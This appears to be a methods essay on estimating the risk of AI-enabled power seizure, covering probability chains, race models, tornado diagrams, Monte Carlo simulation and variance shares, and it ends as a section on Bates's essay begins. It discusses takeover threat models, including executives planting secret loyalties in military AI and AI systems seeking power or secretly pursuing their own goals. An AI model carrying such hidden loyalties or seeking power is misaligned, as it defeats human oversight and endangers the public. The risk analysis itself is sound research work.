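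Comparing a conditional estimate with an unconditional one can create a disagreement or hide one. The reference case's 2.8% is conditional on a window opening and covers four years. Davidson's 10% covers thirty years and, on a literal reading, already includes the chance that powerful AI does not arrive. The comparable reference-case figure is therefore the unconditional thirty-year risk, 4.0%. Both estimates can also be made conditional. With an 80% chance of a window and Davidson's 2% risk without AI, his 10% implies a risk of (10% − 0.2 × 2%)/0.8 = 12% if the window opens, compared with 4.5% in the reference case. Either way, Davidson's estimate is about two and a half times as high, whereas comparing it directly with 2.8% would make it seem three and a half times as high.

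Davidson's 10% already includes his own doubt that powerful AI will arrive, so a reader who multiplies it by their own probability of arrival counts that doubt twice. To substitute their own view, the reader can divide the 10% by Davidson's probability that the window opens, which gives the conditional figure, and then multiply by their own probability. Davidson has not published his probability, so the 12% depends on a guess about what he believes.

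## Other forms of model

A yearly hazard is only one way to model a power seizure. An analyst can instead list what would have to happen for a seizure to succeed, estimate the chance of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply:

P = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

This *chain of conditional steps* needs no record of past coups, so it still works when the count is zero. It also helps people who disagree find the step they disagree about. However, every number in it is usually a judgement.

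### Davidson's two doubtful steps

Davidson reasoned this way when asked on AXRP to explain his 10% estimate for the United States. He began with conditions he considers fairly likely. A very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI. Unless the government takes control of how they use it, power will stay concentrated in those companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks. Those executives will probably want somewhat more power and use their AI to get it. His example was Elon Musk, who he said was altering the chatbot Grok's prompts to promote political views Musk likes.

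Davidson doubted two further steps and suggested a 40% probability for each. First, an executive would have to do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty in an AI, and might be unwilling to go that far or find that new checks had made it too difficult. Second, the plan would have to work. The loyalty would have to spread through military systems that other people inspect, and the executive would have to be confident that the AI was not secretly pursuing its own goals.

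Multiplying the probabilities of the two doubtful steps gives 16%, so the likely conditions would need a combined probability of about 63% to bring the estimate down to 10%. Four conditions at 89% each would be enough, but Davidson gave no numbers for them and described the result only as a rough range. The chain explains why he finds 10% plausible, but he did not calculate the 10% from it. It is also sensitive to small changes. If both doubtful steps had a 30% chance, their product would be 9%, and at 50% it would be 25%.

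The two steps mostly describe a company's chief executive. A president might not need a secret loyalty. Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program military robots to obey the commander-in-chief, which is why he wondered whether to add the probabilities of the two routes. If each had a 16% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.84², or 29%. Adding them gives 32% because it double-counts cases in which both would succeed. Forethought also lists military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and a third independent route with the same chance would raise the chance of at least one success to 41%.

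However, the routes are unlikely to be independent. Both become easier if AI can replace soldiers and nobody inspects it properly, and if they would succeed in exactly the same circumstances, the total stays at 16%. They may also partly exclude each other, because government control of the leading AI systems removes the executives' opportunity, but without that control the president has fewer means of seizing power. If only one route is open at a time, with a 16% chance of success, the total is again 16%. Davidson was right that a second route should raise his estimate, but with these figures the total could not exceed 32%.

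### Putting a window into a chain

Davidson's chain has no transition window and no baseline rate. Lengthening the window from four years to eight raises the reference result from 2.8% to 5.4%, but Davidson's 40% × 40% remains 16% unless the analyst re-estimates the steps. Similarly, an analyst who thinks American institutions have weakened since Davidson spoke has no baseline rate to adjust, and has to decide which step this affects and by how much.

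Time still matters to his reasoning, because he allowed that safeguards might arrive before an executive could plant a loyalty. An analyst can make this explicit by expressing the step as a hazard rate. If 40% is the chance that an executive takes the step within four years, the hazard rate is −ln(0.6)/4, or 12.8% a year. Whether the plan then works depends less on the length of the window, so the probability of success can stay at 40%.

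| Window | An executive takes the step | The plan works | Chain | Reference case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 23% | 40% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 4 years | 40% | 40% | 16% | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 64% | 40% | 26% | 5.4% |

The chain's result now rises with the length of the window, though less than the reference case does. Going from two years to eight multiplies it by 2.8 instead of 3.9, because the chance that an executive takes the step is already high enough that each added year raises it by less.

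### From a chain to a race

Analysts have tested the form of the model more for takeover by AI systems acting for themselves than for power seizure by people. The definition of power seizure excludes AI takeover, so the estimates below don't measure the risk from people and are useful only for their methods. They build on Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates the probability of six steps by 2070, each given the ones before it. Carlsmith's chain of steps leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people.

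| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
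| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A chain is easy to update when only one step has changed. For instance, someone who raises the first step to 95% and leaves the others unchanged gets 7.5%.

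Alex Bates, who writes as Froolow and has taught modelling in health economics, tested a different form of model. Bates compared Carlsmith's chain to a hurdles race with one runner, where all that matters is whether the runner clears every hurdle. In reality, it matters who finishes first. If researchers solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, before an AI catastrophe happens, they prevent it.

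Bates therefore modelled a race between three outcomes: an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic or a totalitarian government that controls the world. Each step had a duration as well as a probability. Bates fixed the probabilities at their averages from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk, drew the dates at random from the survey answers, and ran the race thousands of times. The race gave a 6.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, compared with 9.8% from the chain.

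The risk fell because respondents disagreed about dates. Their median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and their median for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, alignment is always solved a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved first, so when the dates vary, alignment sometimes comes first. In the model, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk because it gave alignment researchers more time.

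Bates acknowledged several weaknesses. The race treats alignment as a single event that removes all the risk, whereas real progress may come in stages. Money or expertise might limit safety research more than time does, and governments might change their funding as the danger grows. Some survey questions were ambiguous. A further problem is that the new model added competing disasters as well as dates, and some of the lost probability moved to nuclear war and totalitarian rule. Part of the fall therefore occurs only because another disaster comes first in the model. Treating totalitarian rule as a competing disaster would be a serious error in a model of power seizure, because a totalitarian takeover may be the event the analyst wants to count.

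A race between a power seizure and safeguards is easy to add to the reference case. If the hazard of a seizure is h a year and safeguards arrive at a constant rate of c a year, the chance that the seizure comes first is

P = h / (h + c)

With a hazard of 0.7% a year and safeguards that take four years to arrive on average (c = 25%), the race gives 2.7%, close to the fixed window's 2.8%. The two forms differ more when the hazard is high. At 25% a year, the race gives 50% and the fixed window gives 63%. Bates's fall of a third therefore does not apply to the reference case, where the hazard is low and the probability depends mainly on how long safeguards take on average.

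### Whether chains give answers that are too low

Critics often say that chains make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of AI takeover, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, by the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2016), quotes Yudkowsky's description of three mistakes. People estimate later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened, they leave out other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can bring any estimate close to zero.

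Nate Soares, who considers AI takeover very likely, applied this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If an analyst is "reasonably uncertain" about every step and gives each one about 50%, a chain of n steps has a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had used both a six-step and a three-step version, and his 5% lies between those two figures. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and he took the gap as a sign that he too had set the probabilities of some later steps too low.

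The mistake about later steps can also affect Davidson's chain. Suppose safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong, and each of his two steps has a 60% chance if they are weak and a 20% chance if they are strong. Each step averages 40%, but the chance of both is the average of 36% and 4%, which is 20%, rather than the 16% given by multiplying the averages. If an executive has managed to plant a loyalty, safeguards are probably weak, so the chance that the plan then works should rise from 40% to 50%. The relative error grows with the number of steps. With six such steps, the true probability is 2.3%, nearly six times the 0.4% given by multiplying the averages.

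Soares also recommends building a chain for the opposite outcome. His example requires three things for humanity to survive, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Similarly, if a democracy needed effective audits of AI systems, military AI that refuses illegal orders and courts that act in time to avoid a power seizure, and each had an 80% chance, it would avoid one 51% of the time. A seizure therefore looks more likely when a model lists what must go right to prevent it than when it lists what must go wrong for it to happen.

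In the same exchange, Carlsmith replied to the survival chain that humanity might survive even if one of the three conditions failed. This objection is at least as strong for power seizure, since a democracy with poor audits is still safe if nobody tries to exploit them. Carlsmith also argued that some outcomes do require several separate things to happen, and that the analyst has to find out how many. His report adds that a very short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many steps are involved. He accepted that his estimate was a lower bound because it omitted some routes, but thought adding a percentage point or two would account for them.

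Jeff Kaufman defends chains on practical grounds. Businesses often estimate how many people will complete a series of steps by estimating each step separately, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. He agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps as if they had happened. The comparison with business gives limited support because a company can observe how many customers complete each step and correct its estimates, which nobody can do for an AI-enabled power seizure.

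The omitted routes are a fair objection to Davidson's estimate, and he raised it himself. But the tendency to avoid extreme probabilities could make his result too high, not too low as Soares describes. Two steps of about 50% give 25% however rare the event really is, and reaching about 3% takes five such steps. A short chain can therefore overstate the risk of a rare event, just as a long chain can understate the risk of a likely one. An analyst who thinks even a determined plotter would almost certainly fail has to be willing to write 5% for that step instead of 40%.

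### Combining models by weight

Martin, Chrisman and Englander built an interactive model that allows for doubts about the chain itself. It starts with Carlsmith's six steps, for which users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of expert reviewers. The reviewers' median implied risk was about 9%, but their answers differed enormously. The model then adds *outside views*, which are based on how similar cases or predictions have turned out rather than on the individual steps. These include the records of past predictions of human extinction and of forecasts about transformative technology, as well as the fate of other species after humans appeared. Users rate how strongly these considerations point to catastrophe, from 0 for no risk to 1 for certainty, and decide how much weight to give them relative to the chain.

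The weights can change the answer as much as any single step. Suppose the chain gives 9% and the outside views give 1%. A simple weighted average gives 7% if the chain counts three times as much as the outside views, 5% if they count equally, and 3% if the outside views count three times as much as the chain. Participants in a later workshop thought the default settings gave the outside views too little weight and suggested equal weights. This was also a judgement, because nothing in the model determines which weights are right.

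The same method can combine the reference case with Davidson's two steps. The reference case is the outside view here because it starts from historical rates. If w is the weight on the chain, then

P = (1 − w) × 2.8% + w × 16%

| Weight on the chain | Combined probability | Share that comes from the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 39% |
| 25% | 6.1% | 66% |
| 50% | 9.4% | 85% |
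| 75% | 12.7% | 95% |

With equal weights, the combined probability comes mostly from the chain. Halving the reference result to 1.4% would lower the combined probability only from 9.4% to 8.7%, while halving the chain's result to 8% would lower it to 5.4%. Even an analyst who gives the chain only a 10% chance of being the better model would get a combined probability nearly one and a half times the reference result. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with equal weights would give the higher estimate less influence and produce 6.9%. But if the weights are the probabilities that each model is right, the ordinary average is correct.

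A quarter seems a more reasonable weight for the chain than a half. The historical record of coups and breakdowns is closer to power seizure than the fate of other species is to AI takeover, and Davidson was thinking aloud when he gave his two 40% figures. A weight of a quarter would give about 6%, though an analyst who had studied each step carefully could justify a higher weight.

The average makes sense only if both models estimate the same event. The 2.8% is the risk over four years if the transition happens, while the 16% is the risk with no time limit if Davidson's likely conditions hold. These are close enough for an illustration. His overall 10% should instead be averaged with the reference case's unconditional thirty-year risk of 4.0%, which gives 7% with equal weights.

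Averaging is also wrong if the models describe different routes to power. An analyst might use the reference case only for coups and takeovers by leaders already in office, and the chain only for a seizure led by a company. If these routes are independent, the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.972 × 0.84, or 18%, about twice the equal-weight average. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the models estimate the same risk or separate risks before choosing weights.

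Counting several states also raises the total, by an amount that depends on how correlated their risks are. For ten states like the one in the reference case, the chance of at least one seizure is 24% if the risks are independent and 2.8% if a seizure happens either in all ten or in none. The chance is about 10% if the danger exists only in a scenario with a one-in-ten probability, such as many governments buying AI with the same undetected flaw, and each state has a 28% risk in that scenario.

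## Tornado analysis: changing one input at a time

An analyst who has settled on a yearly hazard still has to decide which inputs deserve the most attention. A tornado diagram ranks them, and drawing one takes four steps:

1. Fix a central case and calculate its result.
2. Choose a low and a high value for every input, using the same standard for each.
3. Move one input to its low value and then to its high value, recording both results, and return it to its central value before moving the next.
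4. Draw a bar between each pair of results and sort the bars by length, with the longest at the top and a vertical line at the central result.

The second step leaves the most room for choice. O'Reilly's *How to Develop a Tornado Graph* starts with every input at its median and moves each to its 10th and 90th percentiles. *Direction of impact for explainable risk assessment modeling* (Borgonovo, Baucells and colleagues, 2025) mentions the 5th and 95th percentiles as an option. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) leaves the low and high values to managerial judgement.

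The table shows the procedure's results for the reference case, whose values and ranges are illustrative assumptions. The central result is 2.8%. Bar lengths and ratios use unrounded results.

| Input | Low value | High value | Four-year probability | Length of bar | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 0.01% a year | 0.5% a year | 0.4–18.1% | 17.7 points | 45 |
| Multiplier | 2 | 50 | 0.6–13.1% | 12.5 points | 23 |
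| Transition window | 2 years | 8 years | 1.4–5.4% | 4.1 points | 3.9 |
| Shape of the rise | Exponential | Immediate step | 1.1–2.8% | 1.7 points | 2.5 |

The baseline has the largest effect on the estimate, followed by the multiplier, the window and the shape of the rise. The bar for shape extends only to the left because the reference case already uses the shape that gives the highest result. The assumption about whether the hazard falls again would also change the estimate a lot over thirty years, but it has no effect over four.

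### Percentages or ratios

On an ordinary percentage scale, the three longest bars look lopsided. About 87% of the baseline's bar and 82% of the multiplier's lie to the right of the central line. The reference baseline of 0.07% is seven times the low value and about a seventh of the high value, so moving to either value is about the same change as a ratio. But dividing the central estimate of 2.8% by about seven subtracts only 2.4 percentage points, while multiplying it by nearly seven adds 15.4.

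On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios have equal lengths, and the same bars extend almost equally far in both directions. The baseline's bar is less than three times as long as the window's on this scale, compared with more than four times as long on the percentage scale.

The two charts show the same numbers but can leave readers with different impressions. The percentage chart mostly draws attention to how much worse the risk could be, while on the logarithmic chart 2.8% looks as likely to be too high as too low. The percentage scale suits decisions about safeguards, because the expected harm from a seizure is proportional to its probability, so a rise from 2.8% to 18% matters far more than a fall to 0.4%. The logarithmic scale, which shows ratios, is more useful for judging how well an input is known.

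The scale can change the order of the bars. The 2.8% assumes the transition happens. If an analyst added the chance of a transition as a fifth input, ranging from 10% to 100%, the result would run from 0.5% to 2.8%. That bar would be 2.2 points long, shorter than the window's. But its ends would differ by a factor of 5.2, compared with 3.9 for the window, so on a logarithmic scale it would move up to third place.

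### Combinations that no bar shows

Setting the baseline, multiplier and window all low gives an estimate of 0.04%, and setting all three high gives 86%. Both estimates lie far outside the longest bar because the inputs multiply.

Adding up the bars gives badly wrong results. The three upward movements add 28 points to the central result, which would suggest a maximum of about 31%. The three downward movements subtract nearly 6 points, which would leave a probability of about −3%. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) makes the same point with a simpler product, price times quantity. Of the 131 papers it reviews on valuing investments that managers can delay or change, 66% moved one input at a time. Only four used a *global* method, which varies all the inputs together and measures how much each contributes to the spread of results.

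The length of each bar therefore depends on the values the analyst chose for the other inputs. The next table shows the effect of lengthening the window from two years to eight under three settings of the baseline and multiplier.

| Baseline and multiplier | Two-year window | Eight-year window | Length of bar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.12 points | 4.0 |
| Both at reference values | 1.4% | 5.4% | 4.1 points | 3.9 |
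| Both high | 39% | 86% | 47 points | 2.2 |

A safeguard that closes the window early could prevent more than half of all seizures if the baseline and multiplier are both high, but someone who believes both are low can reasonably ignore the window.

An input can also matter without having a bar. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with a standard test function built from sines. Moving each input to the ends of its full range gives an empty tornado diagram, because the function returns to its central value at all those points. Slightly narrower ranges produce bars for two of the three inputs. The third still has none, because it has no effect when the first input is at its central value.

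In the reference case, the exponent *a* determines whether risk accumulates with calendar time (a = 1) or with AI progress (a = 0), through H = 0.028 × (T/4)ᵃ. At the central window of four years, T/4 equals 1, so moving *a* from −½ to 1 leaves the result at 2.8%. The bar for *a* in a tornado diagram would therefore have zero length. With an eight-year window, the same change moves the result from 2.0% to 5.4%.

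### The geometric argument

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes the best-known case against moving one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) repeats the argument with its numbers. The argument represents three inputs as the three dimensions of a cube with sides of length one. Each point in the cube is one combination of values, and the central case is in the middle. Moving a single input to its low or high value leads to the middle of a face, half a unit from the centre. All six such points lie on a sphere that just touches the faces, and none is near a corner, where all three inputs are extreme at once.

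The sphere fills about half of the cube. With more inputs, the corners take up a larger share of the space. In ten dimensions, more than 99.75% of the combinations lie outside the equivalent sphere. The analysis covers even less than the sphere, because it tests only points along the axes. A tornado diagram for ten inputs uses 21 points and includes none of the 1,024 corners.

Saltelli and colleagues accept that changing one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, where an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. They found the method in 34% of 280 highly cited papers, although fewer than a tenth of the papers used a clearly linear model.

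That exception covers much of the reference case. The probability is not linear in the inputs, but the logarithm of the cumulative hazard is:

log H = log(baseline) + log(multiplier) + log(window)

The high baseline raises H by a factor of 7.1, the high multiplier by 5 and the high window by 2. Together they raise it by a factor of about 71, from 0.028 to 2, which gives the 86%. An analyst who knows the formula can calculate every corner of the cube from the bars, so leaving the rest of the cube untested loses no information. The criticism applies fully to more complicated versions of the formula, such as one with an added hazard for AI or an uncertain exponent *a*, and when readers see only the chart.

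The tornado diagram for the three numerical inputs needs only seven calculations, which a sceptical reader can repeat on a pocket calculator. The method is also easy to interpret, as Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge, because any change in the result must come from the one input that changed. O'Reilly's *Figuring Out What Is Important* recommends the chart for deciding which disagreements are worth a long discussion. Suppose two analysts disagree about whether the window will last three years or five, which gives estimates of 2.1% or 3.4%. If they also disagree about whether the American baseline is 0.07% or 0.25%, which gives 2.8% or 9.5%, they should discuss the baseline first.

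A tornado diagram of this model is worth publishing if the two joint extremes appear beside it. Without them, the chart makes the estimate look far more certain than it is. The joint extremes show how far the result could move, but not how likely such results are. If the three inputs were independent and each had a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, all three would do so in one case in 8,000. A Monte Carlo simulation is needed to work out how often the combinations in between occur and how much of the variance each input contributes.

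### How the ranges decide the ranking

Some analysts move every input by the same percentage so that they don't have to judge a range for each one. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of adebrelimab in combination with chemotherapy for first-line treatment*, a study of a lung cancer drug, uses 25% in each direction. In the reference case, this would give the baseline, the multiplier and the window the same bar, from 2.1% to 3.4%. The ranking of these three inputs therefore depends only on the widths of their ranges, so it shows which of them the analyst is least sure about.

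Equal percentage changes do help show how far an input would have to move to reach a given result. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends adding a spiderplot for this purpose, which draws a curve for each input instead of a bar. A probability of 10% requires a cumulative hazard of 0.105, or 3.8 times the reference value. A baseline of 0.26%, a multiplier of 38 or a window of fifteen years would be enough on its own. Of these, only the window would be outside its reference range.

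The length of the window's bar depends considerably on the range chosen for the window. If the range is one to sixteen years instead of two to eight, the bar runs from 0.7% to 10.6%. At 9.9 percentage points, it is still the third longest, but is now close to the multiplier's 12.5. Also narrowing the multiplier's range to 3–30 would reduce its bar to 0.8–8.1%, making it shorter than the window's.

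The baseline's first place also depends on the range chosen for it. If an analyst took the rate only from democracies more than fifty years old and varied only the prior, from Jeffreys to uniform, the baseline's bar would run from 1.8% to 3.6%, making it shorter than the bar for window length. The baseline ranks first because its range also covers uncertainty about which countries belong in the reference class.

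Changing the central case can also reorder the chart. With the baseline fixed at 0.25%, varying the multiplier across its range gives estimates from 2% to 39%, a bar of 37 points. The baseline's bar is still 17.7 points long because it depends only on the ends of the baseline's range and on the other two inputs. For the United States at the end of 2026, the multiplier would therefore come first on a percentage scale, though the baseline would keep its place on a logarithmic scale.

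### Choosing fair ranges

Published studies follow no common standard for how far to vary each input. *Model parameters influencing the cost-effectiveness of sacubitril/valsartan in heart failure* reviews models of heart failure treatments and finds 33 that varied one input at a time. Seventeen used 95% confidence intervals where they could, ten used ranges that seemed plausible, and others varied inputs by fixed percentages, from 5% to 50%. These differences make bars from different models hard to compare.

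Every range in a tornado chart should have the same chance of containing the true value. Suppose the ranges for the baseline and multiplier are meant to have a 90% chance, but the analyst's range for the window, two to eight years, has only a 50% chance. If the window's length follows a lognormal distribution, its 90% range is about nine months to 22 years. The window's bar then runs from 0.5% to 14.1% and becomes longer than the multiplier's because the range has been redefined, without any change in the assumptions about AI or politics.

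Data can supply such a range for only some inputs. *3A.9 Uncertainty analysis* (2016), guidance from PBAC, the committee that advises the Australian government on which medicines to subsidise, calls for interval estimates such as 95% confidence intervals. Where little information exists, it calls for a deliberately broad range, and it does not allow analysts to leave out an input because nobody can estimate its uncertainty. By this standard, the multiplier needs a wide range because the evidence for it is thin. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends structured expert judgement with calibration for AI risks. Calibration means testing experts on questions with known answers to see whether their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time.

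Inputs that depend on each other should change together. PBAC asks analysts to consider these correlations, and Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook them. The baseline and multiplier depend on each other if democracies are safe mainly because soldiers and officials would refuse to help with a seizure. In the simple model of that idea, with would-be seizures held at 0.7% a year, raising the chance of cooperation from 1% to 50% raises the baseline fiftyfold but lowers the multiplier from 100 to 2, so the result stays at 2.8%. Varying the two inputs separately would give this one uncertainty the two longest bars in the chart, although it has no effect on the result in this model.

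Analysts should also write down their reasons for each range before they see the result. Saltelli and colleagues warn that a very wide spread of results can tempt modellers to "massage" the inputs until the output looks more acceptable. The econometrician Edward Leamer, quoted in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), thought that analysts rarely use global methods because "their honesty seems destructive". The lung cancer study gives two reasons for rejecting a range of 50% in each direction. The first, that it might overstate the uncertainty, is valid if evidence supports it. The second, that it would produce "less actionable findings for policymakers", has no bearing on how uncertain the inputs are.

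The temptation to adjust ranges is at least as strong for power seizure, where a small change can make the risk look negligible or alarming. An analyst who revises a range should publish both versions of the chart and explain the change. For the United States, the top of the baseline range could reasonably rise to 1% a year, which would extend the baseline's bar from 18% to 33%. The top of the multiplier's range may also be too low. One reading of Davidson's figures implies a multiplier of 67, which would extend the multiplier's bar from 13% to 17%.

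## Monte Carlo simulation and shares of the variance

A Monte Carlo simulation requires the analyst to specify how likely each value in a range is, whereas a tornado diagram requires only the two ends. The simulation can then show how often extreme results would occur, such as the 86% from three high inputs.

### Running the simulation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a value for each input at random from its distribution.
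2. Calculate P = 1 − exp(−baseline × multiplier × window).
3. Store the result and repeat, usually thousands of times.
4. Summarise the stored results with a median, a mean and an interval.

For the reference case, suppose that each input follows a lognormal distribution centred on its reference value, and that its range is a 90% interval, with a 5% chance of a lower value and a 5% chance of a higher one. Suppose also that the inputs are independent. Like the ranges themselves, these are assumptions chosen for illustration. Each draw then has the form

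input = central value × exp(σ × z)

where z is a random number from the standard bell curve and σ measures how spread out the input is on a logarithmic scale. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, σ = ln(high/low) / 3.29. This gives 1.19 for the baseline, 0.98 for the multiplier and 0.42 for the window.

If the first three random numbers are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.3, the baseline is 0.23% a year, the multiplier 6.1 and the window 4.5 years. The cumulative hazard H is 0.064 and the probability is 6.2%. Many thousands of such draws give these results:

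| Summary | Four-year probability |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.2% |
| Median | 2.8% |
| Mean | 7.5% |
| 95th percentile | 32% |

About a quarter of the draws give less than 1%, and a fifth give more than 10%. About one draw in 270 gives 86% or higher. This is far more often than all three inputs exceed their high values together, because a very high baseline with a moderately high multiplier can also produce a result that high.

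The number of draws affects only how precise the calculation is. The results have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is 0.4 points with 1,000 draws and 0.13 with 10,000. A million draws would fix the mean almost exactly but add no knowledge about coups or AI. Touzet and colleagues list this limitation, "garbage in, garbage out", among the method's drawbacks.

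### Why the mean is higher than the median

The median hardly differs from the original 2.8%, because errors in the inputs are as likely to lower H as to raise it. The mean is 2.7 times as high, because multiplying H by a given factor changes it more than dividing it by the same factor. For example, if an estimate of 0.028 is equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high, the true value is 0.28 or 0.0028, and the average of the two is 0.14, five times the estimate.

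For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2). H has a median of 0.028 and a σ of 1.60, so its mean is 0.028 × 3.6 = 0.10. The mean probability is lower, at 7.5%, because the probability rises more slowly than H when H is large. The tenth of the draws with the highest probabilities, all above 19%, contributes just over half of that 7.5%.

Someone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard should use the mean, because it is the overall chance of a seizure: the sum of the chances under each set of inputs, weighted by how likely those inputs are. A safeguard that halved the hazard would lower the median by 1.4 percentage points but the mean by 3.3, so an official who used the median would undervalue the safeguard by more than half, which could change the decision. The median is still useful for describing a typical draw, and it is less sensitive to assumptions about extreme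 values.

That sensitivity is the main weakness of the mean. If the reference ranges were 80% instead of 90% intervals, the median would stay at 2.8%, but the mean would rise from 7.5% to 10.7%. Few people could say with confidence whether their range for the multiplier has an 80% or a 90% chance of containing the true value. An analyst who publishes a mean should therefore publish the assumed distributions with it.

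### How much each input contributes

The logarithm of H is the sum of the logarithms of the baseline, the multiplier and the window. When independent quantities are added, their variances add too:

Var(log H) = 1.19² + 0.98² + 0.42² = 1.41 + 0.96 + 0.18 = 2.55

Each input's share of the variance is its own term divided by the total, so the baseline's share is 1.41/2.55, or 55%. Every σ is the logarithm of high/low divided by the same constant, so an analyst can calculate the shares without a simulation by squaring the logarithm of each ratio and dividing each square by their sum.

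| Input | High ÷ low | Share with a window of 2–8 years | Share with a window of 1–16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 55% | 46% |
| Multiplier | 25 | 38% | 31% |
| Window | 4, or 16 with the wider range | 7% | 23% |

The inputs rank in the same order by variance share as in the tornado diagram, but the differences are larger because variance grows with the square of a range's logarithmic width. On a logarithmic scale, the baseline's tornado bar is less than three times as long as the window's, but its variance share is eight times as large. Widening the window's range from 2–8 to 1–16 years doubles its logarithmic width, which quadruples its variance and more than triples its share. The median stays at 2.8%, while the mean rises to 8.6%. The window is therefore not a minor input for an analyst who thinks safeguards could take more than a decade.

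These shares describe the variance of log H, which suits questions about ratios. They don't apply to the variance of the probability itself, because a high multiplier adds more percentage points when the baseline is also high. *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, handle such cases. An input's *first-order index* is the share of the variance that it explains on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[P | Xᵢ]) / Var(P)

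To estimate the first-order index, the analyst fixes input Xᵢ at one value, averages P over random draws of the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of P. The *total-effect index* also includes all of the input's interactions with other inputs. It equals the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew all the other inputs exactly.

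| Input | Share of the variance of log H | First-order index for P | Total-effect index for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% | 43% | 67% |
| Multiplier | 38% | 27% | 49% |
| Window | 7% | 4% | 11% |

The first-order indices add up to 74%, and the remaining 26% comes from interactions between inputs. The total-effect indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every input involved. For log H, the inputs' effects only add, so both indices for each input equal its simple share of the variance.

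Sobol indices can also detect an input that a tornado diagram misses, such as the exponent *a*, which sets whether risk accumulates with calendar time or with AI progress. Suppose *a* is equally likely to take any value from −½ to 1. Its first-order index for log H is zero, because its effects at windows longer and shorter than four years cancel out. Its total-effect index is 1.4%, because *a* still affects log H through its interaction with the window. The window's total-effect index falls from 7% to 2%, because an average exponent of ¼ weakens the effect of a longer window.

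### When the baseline and multiplier are related

The simulation assumes that learning the baseline would reveal nothing about the multiplier. Yet if old democracies are safe because soldiers and officials would refuse to help with a coup, low baselines go with high multipliers. With a correlation of ρ between the logarithms of the two inputs, the variance gains another term:

Var(log H) = 2.55 + 2 × ρ × 1.19 × 0.98

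To simulate correlated inputs, the analyst draws z₁ for the baseline and an independent z₂, then uses ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂ for the multiplier. This is a simple case of a *copula*, a function that describes how inputs depend on each other separately from their individual distributions. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for AI risks that are likely to rise and fall together.

| Correlation | 90% interval | Mean |
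|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.9–8% | 3.4% |
| −0.5 | 0.4–18% | 5.1% |
| 0 | 0.2–32% | 7.5% |
| +0.5 | 0.1–49% | 9.8% |

The median is 2.8% in every row. The mean changes by a factor of almost three although each input's range stays the same, so the correlation matters more than many of the choices analysts usually report.

Nobody has measured this correlation. It could be positive if weak constraints on a leader raise both inputs. For an established democracy, a moderately negative value seems more plausible, because most of the uncertainty about its baseline is about how close it is to immune, and refusal is one of the main explanations for immunity. With a correlation of −0.5, the mean is about 5%.

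Simple variance shares do not work when inputs are correlated. With a correlation of −0.5 between the baseline and the multiplier, the total variance is 1.39. Dividing each input's own variance by that total gives 102% for the baseline, 69% for the multiplier and 13% for the window, while the correlation term contributes −84%. A percentage for the baseline alone would therefore mean little. The analyst can instead combine the baseline and the multiplier into a single input, the hazard during the window, which accounts for 87% of the variance.

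### Bates's estimate of 1.6%

The best-known use of Monte Carlo simulation on AI risk is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay by Alex Bates, who later built the race model of AI takeover. The essay estimated the chance that AI escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. The estimate was much lower than most people expected, largely because of how Bates averaged the draws.

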